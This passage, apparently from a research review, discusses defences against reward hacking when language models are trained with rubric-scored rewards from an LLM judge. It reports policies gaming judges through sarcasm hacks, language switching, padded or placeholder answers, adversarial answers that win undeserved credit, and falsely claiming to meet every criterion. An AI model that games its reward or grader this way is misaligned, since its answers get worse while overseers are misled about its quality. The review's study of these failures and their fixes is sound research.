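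*AMARIS* (2026) describes an update procedure that may reduce forgetting. It keeps a core set of criteria fixed, adapts a second set during training, and records lessons from each update for later. The sample lesson in its prompt is that a criterion for wit is "prone to sarcasm hacks". The prompt also discourages drastic changes while the policy is learning well, because they can destabilise it.

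In Shao and colleagues' tests, removing the temporary criteria lowered average benchmark scores by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. The gap could have widened because fixed rubrics became easier to exploit over time. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the policy kept finding useful information that only the updated rubrics rewarded.

The source of the permanent criteria also affected the scores. In shorter runs without updating, rubrics written from GPT-4.1's own knowledge raised the score on a scientific literature benchmark from 73.4 to 83.2 but lowered scores on the other three benchmarks. Rubrics based on search results produced almost the same gain with smaller losses, and slightly improved the HealthBench score. These runs used only science prompts, so the losses may partly reflect narrow training.

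The benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or verified, so they are a reasonable check on overall quality. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the policy copied its sources or used other tricks, with or without the negative criteria. They found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark results.

### Do patches cover only the tricks already seen?

The main objection to patching a rubric is that the policy will find another loophole. Lyu and colleagues' experiments support this, since blocking the first loophole barely delayed exploitation. A list like Huang and colleagues' is especially vulnerable because it describes two habits in specific words and doesn't change as the policy does.

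Defenders of online updating reply that it can find new tricks as they appear. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a new criterion can lower the reward for a trick at the step where the trick first occurs. According to Yang and colleagues, EvoRubrics goes further and trains the rubric generator together with the policy. Yang and colleagues object that all such methods react only to what the policy has already done, whereas an attack can expose a flaw before training starts. But their attacker tries only a few answers per prompt, so it can miss flaws that a policy would find. The two approaches are compatible, and Yang and colleagues describe theirs as a complement to online updating.

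The reply also depends on the model that writes the criteria recognising a new trick. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to watch for answers that switch language, so its criteria against language switching aren't evidence that it discovered the trick itself. Wang and colleagues also found, with their simpler monitor, that some habits are hard to spot in a few answers. Comparing answers with the original model's should make such habits easier to see, but nobody has tested this with a known bias.

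Updating the rubric also does little about mistakes by the judge. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, the model that writes new criteria is given the rubric and the answers but not the judge's verdicts, so it can't detect when the judge credits a claim the answer never makes. It may treat the point as covered because the rubric already has a criterion for it. RubricArmor does better because an attack counts only if the judge used in training gives the answer full marks. Its repairs can therefore reword a criterion that the judge applies too loosely.

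Researchers would need to compare long training runs with fixed and updated rubrics, judged independently, to find out whether updating reduces hacking. Independent judging is particularly important when the rubric changes, because the reward at step 400 no longer measures the same thing as the reward at step 100. The reward could rise because the answers have improved or because the new criteria are easier, and it could fall because the updated rubric penalizes an exploit that the old one missed.

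## Does scoring a random part of the rubric reduce hacking?

Some defences change how the judge's verdicts become a reward, without changing the text of the rubric. The simplest comes from *Rubric Dropout*, which a team led by Scale AI published in August 2026. It ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step.

This study used an independent judge to track the policy during training, which the studies of rubric repair did not do. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench's hard prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for periodic tests but not for grading every training answer.

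Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score, used as the reference, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In a similar run on science prompts, the reference score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same over-optimisation curve with learned reward models.

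Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, all of them hit the length limit, so part of the collapse may have come from answers being cut off.

### How dropout works

For each prompt, a program picks which criteria to ignore, keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted share from the rest. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout doesn't change the compute needed for judging.

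Scoring a random part of the rubric is based on dropout, which randomly switches off units in a neural network during training to stop the network from relying on any one of them. Under a fixed rubric, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the point for good organisation at every step. If the grader randomly drops half the criteria at each step, the summary earns that point only about half the time.

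All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria, as the sprained ankle rubric shows. Answer A leaves out when to see a doctor, and Answer B recommends an unsafe dose of painkiller. The table gives their rewards when dropout removes one of the four criteria.

| Criterion removed | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Rest and compression | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| When to see a doctor | 1.00 | 0.64 |
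| Recovery time | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe dose | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The program scores both answers in each row on the same criteria, so the comparison is fair. If the program picked criteria separately for each answer, two identical copies of Answer A could score 1.00 and 0.67. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

The last row also shows a risk, because a step that ignores the dose criterion favours the dangerous answer. The other rows favour Answer A, so it still wins on most steps. The paper suggests never dropping essential criteria, but it doesn't test this.

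Dropout doesn't change the average direction of training much. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the verdict on one answer minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is proportional to $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{drop}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{drop}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2 .$$

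The factor $1-f$ is the same for every answer, so GRPO's rescaling of the rewards cancels it. The random scoring still adds noise, and it adds more when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. At $f = 0.5$, an advantage of 12 points from one criterion has a standard deviation of 6. If the 12 points come equally from four criteria, the standard deviation is 3.

The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion more than it slows general improvement, but they describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a trick that earns credit on many criteria at once, such as falsely claiming to have met every requirement.

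### Dropping near-duplicates together

RubricHub's rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. In the example about the patient's red foot, four of the 30 criteria reward some version of the explanation about gravity. If dropout removes each of $r$ near-duplicates independently with probability $f$, it removes all of them with probability $f^r$. With $f = 0.5$ and $r = 4$, at least one copy still rewards the same content on an average of 15 out of 16 steps.

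Block dropout groups near-duplicate criteria and drops each group as a whole, which raises the probability of dropping all the near-duplicates in the same step from $f^r$ to $f$, or from one step in 16 to one in two. The researchers group the criteria before training by how similar their wording is. In a rubric about a childhood elbow injury, one group contains four criteria about anatomy, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

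### A slower decline from a similar peak

The table shows average reference scores between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun. These runs drop criteria independently.

| Policy size (parameters) | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
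| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was in medicine, where 50% dropout made no difference for the smallest policy.

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. For the largest policy, 50% dropout raised the peak from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. After the peak, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with it, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended the runs to two passes through the data, but the policies were still exploiting the judge. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 35% of the science criteria against Claude's verdict with dropout, compared with 43% without it.

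Stopping training early works better than dropout. The science policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its peak, ten points above the late average for 50% dropout. In medicine, the difference is about one point. The peak is slightly inflated because it is the best of about 30 test scores, but that can't explain a ten-point gap. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. Periodic checks by a stronger judge would show when to stop, and the log-probability signal proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues might do so without a judge.

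The medical gains may also be partly luck, because the researchers trained almost every configuration only once. They did repeat the run with the largest medical gain, which used a 4-billion-parameter model and 50% dropout. The run in the table scored 26.2 and the repeat scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The two runs had identical settings but differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The science gains are more convincing because most are larger and they appear at every model size.

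The differences between dropout rates are also too small to identify a best rate. For the largest policy in medicine, rates from 20% to 50% gave late scores between 28.5 and 30.1, 60% gave 27.7, and no dropout gave 28.2. The researchers think that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover every aspect of quality, which is plausible.

Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest margin again comes from the medical configuration with repeated runs, where block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair of runs. The gains in science are more consistent, at 1.5 to 2.2 points, but each rests on one pair of runs.

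Dropout also can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for irrelevant paragraphs.

### Giving more weight to informative criteria

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, take nearly the opposite approach and concentrate the reward on certain criteria. They found that for about half the criteria in their datasets, either all of an untrained policy's answers to a prompt met the criterion or none did. These criteria carried 45% to 51% of the weight but gave GRPO no signal.

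The POW3R method raises the weight of criteria on which the answers differ. It divides the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts by the average for its category, moves the result halfway towards 1, and keeps it between 0.67 and 1.5. It then multiplies the criterion's original weight by this factor.

Suppose a category has two equally weighted criteria: mentioning a follow-up appointment and giving the correct dose. Of 16 answers, eight meet the first and one meets the second. The standard deviations of the scores are 0.50 and 0.24, which produce weighting factors of 1.17 and 0.83. The appointment's share of the category's weight would rise from 50% to 59%, although the dose may matter more. POW3R makes such changes gradually and doesn't alter the rubric used for testing.

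Criteria that every answer meets or every answer misses already have no effect in GRPO, so the reweighting affects training only by changing the relative weights of the criteria that vary between answers.

On HealthBench's hard prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 28.0 before training, 29.6 after training with the ordinary weights, and 32.7 after training with POW3R. On questions about images, POW3R reached the same validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Tyagi and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano as the judge in training and GPT-5.4-mini in testing, and did not check for reward hacking with a judge from another model family.

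*Rubric Dropout*, which Tyagi co-authored, includes that check. In the medical run with POW3R, the late reference score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and GPT-4o-mini gave more undeserved credit. When a policy starts to fool the judge on a criterion, some of its answers pass and others fail, so POW3R may give more weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

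The evidence for this concern is weak, though the concern is reasonable. The researchers tested a version without gradual updates or categories, because RubricHub doesn't sort its criteria into categories. The 1.2-point difference between single runs could easily be noise. POW3R also learns faster, so it may simply have reached the decline sooner.

Other methods have different goals. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) selects the most informative criteria so that fewer need judging. Judging half the criteria gave an average score within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits how much any one criterion can separate two answers, which improves the ranking of answers. Neither result shows whether the method makes the reward harder for a policy to game.

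### Criteria that count only together

A reweighted score is still a sum, so meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from outside rubrics, in which format and length components raised the combined reward while answer accuracy fell.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of summing the verdicts by keeping the wording of the medical criteria and changing only how the verdicts were combined. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs. "Physician criteria" are the HealthBench criteria held out from training, and "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt.

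| Reward | Physician criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 30% of the time each, independently. Learning to always meet the third would earn the points on only 9% of attempts, so the policy gains little from learning one easy criterion alone. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying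 urgent care.

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria, but shorter answers or different weights recovered almost none. A single overall score based on the same list did about as well as ProRubric. This counts against the idea that separate verdicts make a reward harder to game, although Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw severe hacking with an overall score.

None of the rewards brought the policy back to its original score on the physician criteria. In a set of repeat runs, the score under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Under ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 at that point but ended at 35.3, so ProRubric mostly delayed the decline. The policy trained with ProRubric could still earn points by adding material that served other groups of criteria, and its answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800. Grouping the original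 criteria helped much less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points.

### Programs and essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a stricter reward with less reliance on a judge. The method, developed at Huawei for questions about images, labels each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The sodium bicarbonate answer with the wrong dose, which scored 0.81 under a weighted sum, would get 0 under this rule.

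When a criterion depends on a specific value, such as a time or a number, a model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy it instead of extracting the value in the answer. It isn't given the image either, because it might solve the problem itself. A judge that also isn't given the image decides the remaining criteria.

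Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on ordinary answers and on deliberately faulty ones. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which a faulty answer got undeserved credit.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) | No final answer (%) | Adversarial answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Correct values visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
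| No program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so a standard test of the judge would not have shown the benefit. But the benefit is modest, and programs don't eliminate the problem. With the full method, adversarial answers got undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria checked by programs, compared with 13.7% of those left to the judge. This is probably because a model still has to extract the value from a misleading answer before the program can check it.

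They then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets for 1,000 steps each. The baseline reward checked only the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. The baseline reached 76.4 to 77.4 at its best checkpoint, depending on the dataset, and the rubric method reached 77.7 to 78.2. On many benchmarks, the baseline's scores levelled off or fell later in training, while the rubric method's scores held up for longer.

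These results are encouraging because many of the benchmark questions have answers that don't depend on a judge's taste. But the baseline was an answer key rather than an ordinary rubric reward, and the new method changed the criteria, the checking and the scoring rule at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Programs could also check about 61% of the criteria in the grading model's training data, a share that would probably be much lower for medical advice or creative writing.
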